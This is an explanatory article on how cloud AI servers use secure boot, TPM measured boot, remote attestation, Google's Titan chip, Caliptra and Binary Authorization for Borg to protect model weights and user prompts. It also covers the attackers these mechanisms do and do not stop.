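# Secure boot and software authorisation for cloud AI servers

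## How a server checks and proves what software it has started

Secure boot and software authorisation control which programs a computer may run, beginning with the first instructions after power-on. Cloud companies use them on their data-centre servers together with remote attestation, which lets a server prove to someone elsewhere which software it has loaded. These techniques are older than today's AI industry and work the same way on other servers. On an AI server, they protect the model weights and users' prompts in particular. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. Prompts may contain medical histories or unpublished source code.

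Encryption protects model weights and prompts while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. It helps much less while they are in use, because the server has to decrypt them to compute an answer, and the software controlling the machine can usually read them then. Their owners therefore want the server to start only approved software, and want evidence that it has done so before they send it anything valuable.

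### From power-on to the first prompt

A server runs code whenever it is plugged in, even before anyone switches it on. This code runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection and firmware (software stored in a device's chips that runs before, or beneath, the operating system). Administrators use the BMC to start, repair and reinstall the server remotely. Microsoft noted when it introduced Hydra, a hardened BMC, that GPU enclosures can have one too. BMCs have privileged connections to the processors for collecting debugging data, and attackers target those connections to bypass the usual defences.

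Once the BMC or the power button has turned on the main board, the central processor runs the boot firmware from a flash chip. On most servers this firmware follows the UEFI industry standard. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of its own servers, described how they start in 2020. The boot firmware initialises the hardware and runs a small program from the network card. That program downloads a bootloader, the bootloader fetches the Linux kernel with its first drivers and a file system, and the kernel loads further drivers and starts the applications. Other operators read the bootloader from a local disk. In a cloud, a hypervisor often runs at the kernel's level and divides one physical server into virtual machines, each of which then goes through its own start-up.

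The GPU has its own start-up sequence, which the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. A security processor inside the GPU begins executing from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the central processor, and finishes its own start-up before the operating system loads the GPU driver. The driver then sends the security processor the memory address of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash and a signature. The security processor checks and starts that firmware, which then checks and loads the GPU's main firmware. Only then can the inference program, which runs the model to produce answers, copy the weights into GPU memory and accept prompts.

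A server has to check its software from the first stage of startup, because each stage controls what the next one is. A doctored bootloader can alter the kernel while loading it, and a doctored kernel can give every later program, including antivirus software, false information about the machine. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, describes this kind of malware, called a bootkit, as persistent code that has full privileges and starts before the defences do.

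### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash identifies a program exactly. It doesn't show who wrote the program.

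To create a digital signature for a program, a publisher hashes the program and combines the hash with a private key. The publisher distributes the matching public key, and anyone who has it can check the signature. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bits. It does not prove that the program is good or that the checker has the right public key.

If the boot firmware checks the bootloader, something else has to check the boot firmware. This chain of checks begins with the root of trust, a component that everyone assumes works correctly because nothing else in the machine could detect if it didn't. Designers keep this component small and put it where software cannot rewrite it.

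Cloudflare at first began its boot checks in the UEFI firmware, but that firmware sat on a rewritable chip and nothing checked it. The company then moved the starting point to a small security processor inside AMD's server chips. This processor's read-only code contains a hash of AMD's root signing key. The processor verifies its own second-stage code, then the first block of the boot firmware, and only then lets the main processor cores run. To test this, Cloudflare's engineers put an older, unsigned firmware image on a prepared machine and restarted it. The machine would not start, and they had to restore the signed image through the BMC. This small test is fair evidence that the setup blocks unsigned firmware. However, an attacker who controls the BMC could disable such a server at will, or install an older image that has a valid signature.

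### Blocking, recording and reporting

Secure boot blocks unapproved software by having each stage run the next only if the next stage's signature, or in some cases its hash, is on an approved list. UEFI firmware keeps an allow list and a deny list, and runs a program only if it is on the allow list and not on the deny list. Changing either list requires a command signed with one of a few designated keys. By default, the allow list admits most mainstream operating systems because it contains Microsoft's certificates. Cloudflare replaced these with its own so that its servers accept only what Cloudflare has approved.

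The setting "on" does not guarantee that the firmware has checked all the software the server starts. The NSA notes that some machines have a fast start-up mode in which the firmware does not check components that have not changed or that it uses often. It also notes that the firmware's own checks end at the bootloader, which then has to check the kernel. A fault in the bootloader can therefore compromise everything that starts after it.

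Measured boot records the software that a server starts. Each stage of the boot hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to protected storage. On most servers this storage is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard chip or virtual device. The latest edition of its specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, dates from March 2026. The TPM does not check the measurements or stop the machine, so malware can still start, but it cannot remove the entry it leaves.

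The TPM signs a statement of its recorded values, called an attestation report. A remote party, the verifier, checks the report against a list of accepted measurements.

A machine can do any one of these without the others, and administrators often confuse them. Secure boot acts locally and cannot by itself prove to an outsider that it is active. The TPM can record secure boot's keys and lists, but a verifier checks that record only if someone has set it up to do so. The NSA warns that having a TPM or disk encryption does not mean secure boot is on.

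### The update rule and a worked example

A TPM stores measurements in a small set of platform configuration registers. Most of them start at zero when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then computes

new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means "written one after the other". The register stays the same size however many measurements go into it, and its content depends on all of them and on their order.

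Real values are 64 hexadecimal digits long, so this example uses two-digit decimal values and defines H as the remainder after division by 97. The boot firmware has the measurement 41, a network driver has 27 and the kernel has 58. An attacker then changes one byte in the driver, which changes its measurement to 28.

| Stage | Approved software | Changed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 00 | 00 |
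| Boot firmware (41) | H(0041) = 41 | H(0041) = 41 |
| Network driver (27, changed: 28) | H(4127) = 53 | H(4128) = 54 |
| Kernel (58) | H(5358) = 23 | H(5458) = 26 |

The kernel is identical in both columns, but the register ends at 26 instead of 23 because the result of the last step also depends on the driver's measurement. The order also affects the result, so measuring the approved kernel before the approved driver would give 85.

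The toy example also shows why the scheme needs a strong hash function. Once the changed driver is running, it can send the TPM any number it likes in place of the kernel's measurement. With this H it would send 55, since H(5455) = 23, and the register would hold the same value as after an unmodified boot. With SHA-256 it would have to find a measurement that produces one particular 256-bit value, which no existing computer could do. The driver also cannot delete its own entry, because the firmware recorded it before the driver ran.

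That argument holds only if the component that records the first measurement is trustworthy. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues observe in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a TPM is passive and depends on another component to feed it values, so that component is part of the system one has to trust. Cloudflare explains that compromised boot firmware can submit the measurements of approved software while loading something else, and a remote verifier will accept them. Checking the boot firmware from hardware, as AMD's security processor does, prevents this when the compromised firmware lacks a valid signature.

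In practice, the stages are recorded across several registers. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* assigns the basic firmware to register 0, UEFI drivers to register 2, bootloaders to register 4 and the secure-boot policy to register 7. Of registers 0 to 7, NVIDIA supplies reference values only for 0 and 7, so an owner who compared only those values would miss a changed UEFI driver. Since a register's final value does not identify which component changed, the machine also keeps an ordinary log of every measurement. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log, checks that the result matches the signed value, and can then examine each entry.

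### The verifier's challenge

To begin an attestation, the verifier chooses a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server. The TPM signs the nonce and a hash of the selected registers, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server returns the signature and the log. The verifier then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It checks the signature, the nonce and the log, and finally compares the measurements with its accepted values.

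Software on the server could write a fake report and try to have the TPM sign it. To prevent this, the specification requires every genuine report to start with a fixed marker. The TPM does not use the attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the marker, and a verifier rejects any report without it.

The nonce prevents replay, in which a compromised server saves a report from when it was healthy and sends it again later. The verifier can tell that the chip signed the report after the challenge went out, but not that the measurements are equally recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a report may be much older than its signature, and that the machine's state may change immediately afterwards. For example, a server that last restarted ninety days ago will return a new signature over measurements that are ninety days old.

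An AI server complicates the exchange because it contains several computers that start up separately. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes hardware with one root of trust for the main processor and another for a network card that has its own processor. Google's job scheduler sends a challenge to each root of trust and compares the responses with a signed policy for that machine, which specifies the identity of each chip. The BMC carries the messages but holds none of the signing keys, so a compromised BMC could not forge a report, although it could fail to deliver one.

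GPUs add their own report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the result of checking it includes, such as the nonce, whether secure boot is on, and whether the firmware versions match the reference files. A reply in the developer-forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and fuses, including the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. The driver runs on the central processor, so its measurement has to come from there. A verifier that accepts only the GPU's report leaves the driver unchecked, although the driver handles everything sent to the GPU.

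Checking a server's software improves security only if someone acts on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) states that a verifier does nothing for security if it only writes reports to a log nobody reads. The verifier must be able to withhold something the server needs. Google withholds jobs and user data until a machine passes the check, and sends machines that fail for automatic reinstallation. Most failures there come from faulty software releases rather than attacks, so a rising failure rate also halts the release. False alarms are expensive on AI clusters because, as the Trusted Computing Group points out, these machines need almost every component working, and one wrong signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected. This gives operators a constant reason to make exceptions, which are perhaps the most common reason a sound check stops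 protecting servers.

### Sealing and rollback

Sealing uses the same registers to control access to a secret. Software gives the TPM the secret and the register values required to release it. The TPM encrypts the secret with a key that stays inside the chip, and later decrypts it only if the registers hold those values. Someone who steals the disk or restarts the server with a modified kernel therefore gets only ciphertext. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes how Azure servers that pass attestation receive credentials sealed to their register values. Google does something similar with its own security chip, Titan.

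Sealing ties a secret to exact measurements, and a legitimate update changes those measurements just as an attack does. To keep access to the secret, the owner has to seal it again for the new values before updating, or seal it to a rule such as "any configuration that this key has signed".

A key-release service runs outside the server and hands over a decryption key only after checking an attestation. In one of the reference cases given by Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer protects a machine-learning model by delivering it in encrypted form, and its service releases the key once the device has proved its state. Confidential virtual machines with GPUs can receive model weights in the same way. A sealed secret is tied to the configuration chosen when it was sealed, whereas a service can stop accepting a kernel as soon as someone finds a flaw in it. Under either method, a key cannot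 be recalled once it has reached the server's memory, and it may be exposed on the way there. Google's threat model includes an attacker who places an interposer, a small circuit that can read or alter the signals between two components, on the wires between the processor and the root of trust to capture a credential after decryption.

In a rollback attack, an attacker reinstalls an old firmware release with a known flaw and then exploits the flaw. The server accepts the old release because its signature is still valid. The usual defence is to put a version number in the signed image and store a minimum version, which can only be raised, in hardware. The hardware may allow only a few increases. In the AMD scheme that Cloudflare adopted, an optional protection against old signing keys uses a four-bit counter made of fuses that cannot be restored once blown, so it can advance only a handful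 of times in the chip's life.

Google ties versions to keys instead. Version X of the security chip's firmware can obtain the keys for version X and every earlier version, but not the key for X+1. After fixing a serious flaw, Google issues new credentials under the new version's key, which a chip rolled back to earlier firmware cannot decrypt. One simple way to get this property is a chain of hashes, in which the key for version 6 is the hash of the key for version 7. Version 7 can then compute the older key in one step, while version 6 would have to reverse the hash function to get the newer one, which is impractical. An old list of approved software would still approve old software, so Google also puts a revocation number in each signed policy.

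### Authorised code and safe code

When all of this works, the verifier learns only that a particular machine has loaded code with particular hashes since its last restart, and that someone approved that code, though people tend to assume it proves more.

Approved code can have flaws, and the NSA reviews two cases in which attackers used signed software to get past secure boot. BlackLotus, a Windows bootkit, exploited a flaw in a legitimate bootloader to turn off enforcement from that stage onwards, while the machine continued to report that secure boot was active. BootHole was a flaw in GRUB, a bootloader common on Linux, that allowed a malformed configuration file to run arbitrary code. The remedy in both cases was to add the flawed versions to the deny list, but on many devices the list did not have enough memory to hold them all. Attestation has an advantage over local blocking here,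 because a verifier's list of unacceptable hashes can be as long as necessary and adding an entry does not require updating every server.

In a third case, PKFail, the fault was in how software was approved. Manufacturers had shipped devices with test certificates, and some of the matching private keys had become public. Anyone with one of these keys could authorise their own malware, which would then pass a correctly working signature check.

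Code can also change after it has started. If an attacker sends a request that exploits a memory error in the inference program, the program in memory no longer behaves like the file that the server measured, but the registers that hold the measurements stay the same. Microsoft continues to check signatures after start-up on drivers and other code with kernel access, which stops an intruder from loading an unapproved driver. An attack that alters code already in memory can avoid these checks because it does not have to load a driver.

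Model weights are data, so measuring the code does not by itself verify them. An approved inference program will run whatever weights it finds at the expected location unless something checks them, so someone could swap in a cheaper model, or a version trained to misbehave, without changing any measurement of the code. In principle, the program can prevent this going unnoticed by hashing the weights and adding the result to a register before it uses them. Alternatively, it can contain the expected hash and refuse to run weights with a different one, in which case the measurement of the program also covers the weights. Both methods require someone to build the check into the program and the verifier to know that it is there.

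An operator can use a correct hash to identify a release from its own build system, though Google concedes that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software. A customer who did not write the software cannot tell from the hash alone what the software does. The Trusted Computing Group argues that the hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit or published code. It also considers a case in which a government compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. Every server would then attest correctly to the malicious version.

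### The attackers

How much protection these mechanisms give depends on who is attacking and from where. The six attackers below differ in what they can access and whose approval they can obtain.

| Attacker | Starting position | What the mechanisms stop or expose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder with administrator rights | Controls the operating system over the network, perhaps the BMC too | Altered boot software that would survive a restart; use of sealed secrets after such a change | Reading memory, and secrets already released, until the next restart |
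| Malicious tenant | Rents a virtual machine or a whole server | Modified firmware left behind for the next customer | Flaws in the approved hypervisor; leaks through shared hardware |
| Technician with physical access | Can open the machine, swap parts and attach devices | Unsigned firmware on a replaced chip; reading a stolen disk | Interposers on the wires between chips |
| Cloud operator | Runs the hypervisor, the building and often the verifier | Unapproved software, if the customer or another outsider runs the verifier | Almost everything, if the customer must take the operator's word for the result |
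| Developer able to change code | Writes or approves software that the company then signs | Nothing at start-up; the measurement can later show which servers ran the change | Malicious code with a valid signature |
| Supplier | Makes chips, boards or firmware, or handles them in transit | Firmware altered after signing; counterfeit chips without a valid certificate | Flaws or back doors present before the supplier signed |

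The supplier's row covers many companies. Microsoft says many parties handle a server before it reaches production, which creates chances to tamper with its hardware or firmware or to install spyware. Attackers also move between rows. For example, an intruder who steals a developer's login doesn't need to defeat secure boot, because the company's own build system will sign the malicious code.

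## Google's Titan chip and credentials that unlock only after an approved boot

Google builds its own root of trust, a small microcontroller called Titan, into its data-centre servers. Its engineers designed the first version in 2014, and *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) publicly explained how it works. Titan checks the boot firmware before the main processor can run any of it. It also guards a credential that the server needs to work with Google's other servers, so a server that boots an unapproved kernel may run normally but receive no work.

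Much of Google's documentation on the scheme dates from 2024, and Google warns that its systems may have changed since. The chip still seems to be central, as *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) again describes Titan as the root of trust across Google's fleet.

### Between the flash chip and the processor

On many servers, the components that need the boot firmware read it directly from its flash chip. Google wires Titan between the flash chip and the BMC, chipset and processor, so Titan can read every byte of the firmware before they do.

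Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, a document from January 2025, describes the order of events at power-on. Titan first holds the processor in reset, which stops it from executing anything. Titan's read-only code tests the chip's own memory for tampering, checks the signature on Titan's firmware and starts that firmware. The firmware then checks the signature on the contents of the boot flash. Titan keeps the processor in reset, with no access to the flash, until this check succeeds. The processor then runs the boot firmware, which can measure the programs it loads next and send the measurements to Titan.

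Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning that Google knows what the machine ran from the first instruction onward, and which microcode patches (corrections to the processor's built-in instructions) the processor fetched before that. An ordinary TPM cannot establish this alone because it depends on the boot firmware to report its own measurement, whereas Titan reads the firmware directly from the flash chip.

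Titan repeats the signature check whenever someone tries to write new firmware to the flash chip, and rejects images that Google has not signed. This stops an intruder who already controls the running server from installing a back door that survives a reinstallation of the operating system, or a broken image that leaves the board unable to start. The check matters especially for customers who rent a whole server and have direct access to its hardware. Google switches the machine off and on again between two such customers and confirms that all of its parts give the expected measurements, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*.

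### Sealing the machine's credential

Each server in Google's production network has a machine credential consisting of a private key, the matching public key and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Servers check each other's certificates before exchanging traffic. A server without a working credential can't take part in the network, even if it is physically connected.

Google seals this credential to the software that the server is supposed to run. Google describes the process as follows:

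1. The system that manages the machines starts a software update and tells the credential service which versions the server should run.
2. The credential service asks the server's Titan chip for a sealing key. The key comes with a policy, and Titan will use the key only if the server has started the software that the policy names.
3. The credential service compares the policy with the versions from step 1. If they match, it issues a new credential.
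4. The credential service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the encrypted copy goes onto the server's disk.

The comparison in step 3 protects against a server that is already compromised when the update begins. Such a server might return a key with a laxer policy that its malicious kernel would satisfy. Titan's signature shows the credential service which policy the key has, so the service can refuse to issue the credential.

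At the next restart, Titan measures the boot firmware, the boot firmware measures the kernel or hypervisor, and the kernel or hypervisor measures the applications above it. If the measurements satisfy the policy, Titan decrypts the credential and makes it available to the operating system.

If an intruder rolls the server back to last year's kernel, which has a known flaw but a valid Google signature, the kernel still starts. However, its measurement doesn't match the policy, so the credential stays encrypted. The server can't authenticate itself to any other machine, and Google's scheduler gives it no jobs until automatic repair restores the right kernel.

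A server that can use its credential must have started the software in the policy, so the credential also serves as evidence of what the server booted. Google calls this implicit attestation, because the server at the other end of the connection doesn't have to examine any measurements. It only checks a certificate, which it would do anyway, so the scheme adds little enough work to be used on every connection in a very large fleet.

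As with any check at start-up, an intruder who takes over the approved kernel while it is running can still use the decrypted credential.

### Recovering from a flaw in the kernel, the boot firmware or Titan itself

The easiest case is a kernel flaw in version A that version B fixes. Google installs B across the fleet and issues each server a new credential whose policy only B can satisfy. It also revokes the old credentials, since a server that missed the update could otherwise keep using the one sealed to A. Any server still running A loses access to the fleet until it updates, and Google doesn't have to find it first.

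A flaw in the boot firmware is more dangerous, because an attacker who controls the firmware can make it report a false hash for the kernel. The remedy is again a new version and a new credential. This works only because Titan measures the boot firmware, so flawed firmware can't falsify its own measurement.

If Titan's own firmware is flawed, nothing it reports is reliable, including its version number. Google therefore relies on Titan's bootloader, which runs before the firmware. The bootloader checks the firmware's signature, reads the version number from the signed image and passes it to a circuit that derives keys for that version and all earlier ones.

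Suppose firmware version 7 has a serious flaw and Google releases version 8 to fix it. Google then issues a new machine credential bound to the key for version 8.

| Firmware on the Titan chip | Keys it can derive | Credential bound to 7 | Credential bound to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, with the flaw | Up to 7 | Can decrypt | Cannot decrypt |
| 8, with the fix | Up to 8 | Can decrypt | Can decrypt |

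Firmware 8 can still derive the key for firmware 7, so secrets from before the update remain readable. An attacker who reinstalls firmware 7 can exploit its flaw but can't decrypt the new credential. The attacker can still decrypt the credential bound to firmware 7, so Google has to revoke it. The certificates behind Titan's signatures also contain the firmware version, so a chip running version 7 can't impersonate one running version 8.

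Google Cloud calls this version number a security version number, and it increases when a release fixes a vulnerability. Google contributed to similar features in the TPM specification so that other manufacturers' chips can shut out their own old firmware. Google's latest Titan chips implement these features.

This method can't repair a flaw in the read-only code or the key-derivation circuit, because both are below the firmware and Google can't update them. It also doesn't help if someone signs malicious firmware as version 9. To make that harder, Google keeps the signing key for Titan's firmware in an offline device that several people must unlock together.

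### How a chip gets its identity

The protections described so far work only if Google can tell a genuine Titan chip from an imitation. A fake chip could approve any firmware and sign whatever measurements Google expected to see. Google guards against fakes at the factory where a contractor packages and tests the chips.

New Titan chips are set up in a secure room that has a camera in each corner and a door meant to open only in operational emergencies. Nobody is inside during the set-up. A machine connects each new chip to another Titan chip, the Scribe, which supplies the set-up program. The new chip checks the program's signature, generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe never receives the secret. The new chip derives a key pair from the secret and sends out only the public key, in a record that the Scribe signs and Google stores in a registry. When a server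 joins the production network, Google looks up its Titan chip's public key in the registry.

A thief might instead steal a Scribe to sign records for counterfeit chips. Google Cloud explains that a Scribe holds its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power. To recover the key, the Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt it.

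This description of the precautions comes from Google. If they work as described, a factory worker can't copy a chip's secret, because the secret never leaves the chip. They don't protect against a back door in the chip's design. Savagaonkar and Porter say that Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce that risk. That may reassure Google, but its customers still have to trust Google's designers.

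### Insiders and the supply chain

Titan is part of Titanium, Google's larger set of hardware protections, which also includes custom motherboards and processors for encrypting stored data and network traffic. Google Cloud says it designed Titanium to resist employees or contractors with physical access to the machines, insiders with logins to Google's systems, and outsiders who break in remotely, often by taking over an employee's account.

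Repair technicians are a risk because they have a good reason to open servers. A technician might steal a drive, freeze a memory module to preserve its contents and read it elsewhere, or plug in a device that reads memory through an expansion slot. Titan does little against these attacks. Google instead encrypts drives and memory, leaves unnecessary connectors off its boards, and uses hardware that restricts which memory a plugged-in device can reach.

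Titan detects changes to a server's firmware. A compromised manufacturer, someone handling the board in transit or an insider in the data centre could install malicious firmware. Even if an attacker rewrites the flash chip directly, Titan measures the new contents and reports them to Google's control systems, which keep the machine out of service.

Insiders with logins could also send a defective image to motherboards across the fleet and ruin them all at once, or send out an old Google release with a known vulnerability and use it to take control. Titan rejects unsigned images and enforces Google's revocation of old ones. As a second defence, the custom boards keep backup firmware for critical devices and connect their security chips over separate wiring, so a machine can recover when its normal network connection no longer works. The latest designs can rebuild a whole machine from a single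 working Titan chip.

Google describes what it designed the system to do, but gives no results from attempts to defeat it. The list is still useful because it is specific about what Titan does not cover. The chip cannot recognise malicious code that Google itself has signed. Google leaves that problem to Binary Authorization for Borg, which it uses to approve its application code.

### The wires between Titan and the processor

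Titan and the processor are separate chips, and Google's threat model includes an interposer placed on the wires between them. An attacker would need specialised hardware and physical access to an open server. With the decrypted machine credential, they could impersonate that server inside Google's network while running their own software on it.

An interposer that can alter signals as well as read them could let Titan approve the genuine firmware and then deliver something else to the processor. Google Cloud acknowledges that an attacker can get around an external root of trust by tampering with this relatively slow connection. Other interposers target memory modules instead, to attack the encrypted memory of confidential virtual machines.

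Caliptra moves the measurement inside the processor. It is an open-source design for a root of trust that manufacturers build into their own chips, such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. Because Caliptra is on the same silicon as the processor, it measures the firmware after the firmware has crossed the motherboard. It then signs the measurement with a key that stays inside the chip. An interposer can still change the firmware on the way, but it can't make the changed firmware produce the approved measurement.

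The processor still has to receive its credential from Titan. As of 2024, Google's approach was to combine Caliptra with two interfaces from the Trusted Computing Group, one of them the TPM's. In outline, Caliptra, the built-in root of trust, gives the processor an identity that it can prove with a key the interposer doesn't have. Titan can then check the processor's identity and what software it has started before releasing the credential.

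Caliptra also measures the settings that control a chip's debugging interfaces. Engineers need these interfaces to diagnose faults, but the interfaces also give deeper access to data than anything else in a server. If someone has left one open, Google's control systems can detect this from the chip's report and withhold work from the machine. Caliptra can't protect against a manufacturer that puts a back door elsewhere in the same chip.

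Caliptra takes little silicon. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete system at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and for storing and moving keys. Modern server processors and GPUs have tens of billions of transistors.

It is much harder to say how many servers have Caliptra, because none of the sources cited here gives its share of any fleet. Bryankel writes of "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no chips. Google Cloud's Titanium document describes Caliptra as part of the architecture in 2024. Its Titan document says only that "newer" installations use built-in roots of trust to counter interposers, so Google's older servers, which have only the external chip, presumably remain exposed. In August 2026 CHIPS Alliance (2026), the industry group that hosts the project, announced a series of conference sessions related to Caliptra,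 two of them on version 2.2. Speakers in the series came from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA, among others, so the major chip companies are clearly still investing in the design.

### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a separate chip that does the same kind of job as Titan but has a public design. Google has developed it with lowRISC, a non-profit company, and others. A customer who can't examine Titan could examine OpenTitan's design or hire someone to do it. Even if the design is flawless, that doesn't prove that the chip in a particular server matches it.

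OpenTitan has taken longer to reach data centres than Google planned. In *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), Google said it expected the chip in Chromebooks that year and in data centres shortly afterwards. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that engineers were still preparing it for data centres, with deployment due later that year. Google does not appear to have confirmed that deployment since.

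The evidence about the chip's quality is better than for most security hardware. Google reports running more than 40,000 tests a night, which exercise over 90% of the design. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has also tested engineering samples and production versions of the physical chip, under what its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* calls a strong attack model. The tests led to several hardening measures, so the institute evidently found things worth fixing. Its announcement doesn't list these measures, and the institute is now an official partner of the project. Caliptra also includes parts of OpenTitan.

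### TPUs and machines made of several parts

On an AI server, a Titan chip on the main board could approve the host's kernel while an accelerator ran unapproved software. Google can also pair a Titan chip with an accelerator, as it does with a main processor. For machines with several roots of trust, it uses both the sealed credential and the explicit challenge from the job scheduler.

The signed policy for such a machine identifies each chip and, according to Google, also gives the firmware version the chip should have, the measurement expected at each stage of its start-up and its physical position in the machine. A technician who replaces a card with another genuine card of the same model will therefore cause a failure until Google's systems have recorded the repair. This is inconvenient, but it also prevents an attacker from secretly installing a genuine card that they have prepared elsewhere.

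Google stores the policy on the machine it describes. The machine can't usefully alter it, because the scheduler checks Google's signature and its own copy of the list of revoked policies. This means Google doesn't need a central database whose failure would stop it from starting any jobs. The drawback is that a revocation takes effect at each scheduler only when the new list arrives, though Google has a faster route for emergencies. A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials for the particular job.

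### Private AI Compute and its outside audit

Google uses these mechanisms to back a public promise about Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on personal data from users' phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that nobody but the user, not even Google, can access this data.

A request from a phone goes first to confidential virtual machines on ordinary servers with AMD processors, then to TPUs, which run the model. These TPUs use what Google calls a hardened platform, available since Trillium, the sixth TPU generation. Google says the platform offers protection "comparable" to that of a confidential virtual machine. Only attested programs can run there, nobody can log in to a command line, and the hardware has protections against physical extraction of data.

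Titan is the root of trust for attesting these servers, from the first changeable code up to the operating system. As with the sealed machine credential, a server gets access to a secret key only if it passes. Users' phones then send data only to servers that can show they control that key.

The security company NCC Group reviewed the system for Google in 2025, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the review. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public report. According to the summary, a phone checks a server using a fixed public key, whose private half stays in a Google service called Keystore. Keystore will use the private key for a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.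 The phone therefore relies on both Keystore and Borg Prime to carry out these checks correctly.

Anderson and colleagues found no flaw that gave direct access to users' data. They found that the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' internet addresses might identify a user in some conditions, though they considered this hard to exploit. They also found ways to overload parts of the system, and a gap in the protocol between phone and server whose consequences they could not determine. Google said it was working on the findings.

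Some of the evidence came through Google's own tools. For example, Google deliberately crashed three programs while sharing a screen with the consultants, to show that crashes don't leave copies of user data behind. NCC Group could not establish that user data never reached any other program. The review excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps. It covered the TPU platform only as part of the overall architecture and examined other components in detail.

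The consultants concluded that users get strong protection from a malicious insider, because no single person can subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. Google as an organisation still could, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that sends a copy of the data elsewhere. The consultants regard this power as unavoidable, because the data has to be readable inside a chip that Google designed, and the cryptographic methods that would avoid this are far too slow for AI models.

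That argument is convincing for the chip but weaker for the token. Google would have to design, manufacture and install new hardware to add a secret channel to a TPU, but it could issue a false token by changing software. An outside check on attestation would make issuing a false token riskier, even if everyone still had to trust the hardware. Google has taken a step towards this by publishing hashes of the service's programs before they handle traffic. In November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Their inspection would help to show whether the servers run those programs and nothing else.

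The audit was about users' data rather than model weights. Google owns Gemini's weights, so for them it matters less that Google as a whole could get around the system. Google's concern is theft by an insider or an intruder, and the parts of the design that keep administrators out of the servers are relevant to that too.

### TPUs for other companies' secrets

A customer that puts its own weights on Google's TPUs may also want protection from Google itself. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a system for such customers on 9 November 2026. The TPU 8tx has AMD host processors, and *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the two companies call it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing.

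AMD says the host processor's protected area extends to the TPUs and checks each TPU's identity and security settings before allowing it direct access to protected memory. Prompts and weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the accelerator, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU is computing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. For now, the evidence for the 8tx's security comes mainly from AMD's and Google's own descriptions.

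Some customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. The people with physical access will then work for someone other than Google, and a model developer may have to send its weights to a building where neither it nor Google controls who opens the servers. Attacks on the wires matter more there than in Google's own buildings, which have guards and metal detectors.

In 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service, to Google's servers with NVIDIA GPUs, where Titan is one of the roots of trust. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised, so Titan's signature is not enough on its own.

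## Google's Binary Authorization for Borg and who may approve software

A Titan chip can verify that a server started an approved operating system. The programs that handle users' data and model weights run on top of that system, and engineers replace them far more often. Google controls these programs with a separate check, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which lets a program run only if its code and settings have gone through Google's review and build process.

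In its first paper on BAB, Google (2019) presented the system as a defence against insider risk, a term that includes outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the check works.

### Borg and the identity of a job

Borg is the software that decides which of Google's machines run which programs. It runs Search, Maps and YouTube, among other services, and starts more than four billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. To run a program, an engineer submits a job, which names the containers and their startup settings, and Borg finds machines with enough room.

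Each job runs under the identity of a service, such as the mail service, rather than that of the engineer who started it. Borg Prime, the central controller, gives the job a certificate for that identity, and other services use the certificate to decide which data the job may access. Only the staff who run a service can deploy jobs under its identity.

Just before issuing the certificate, Borg Prime checks with BAB whether the job meets the policy for that identity, even if the engineer is entitled to deploy it. If it doesn't, the job gets no certificate and doesn't start.

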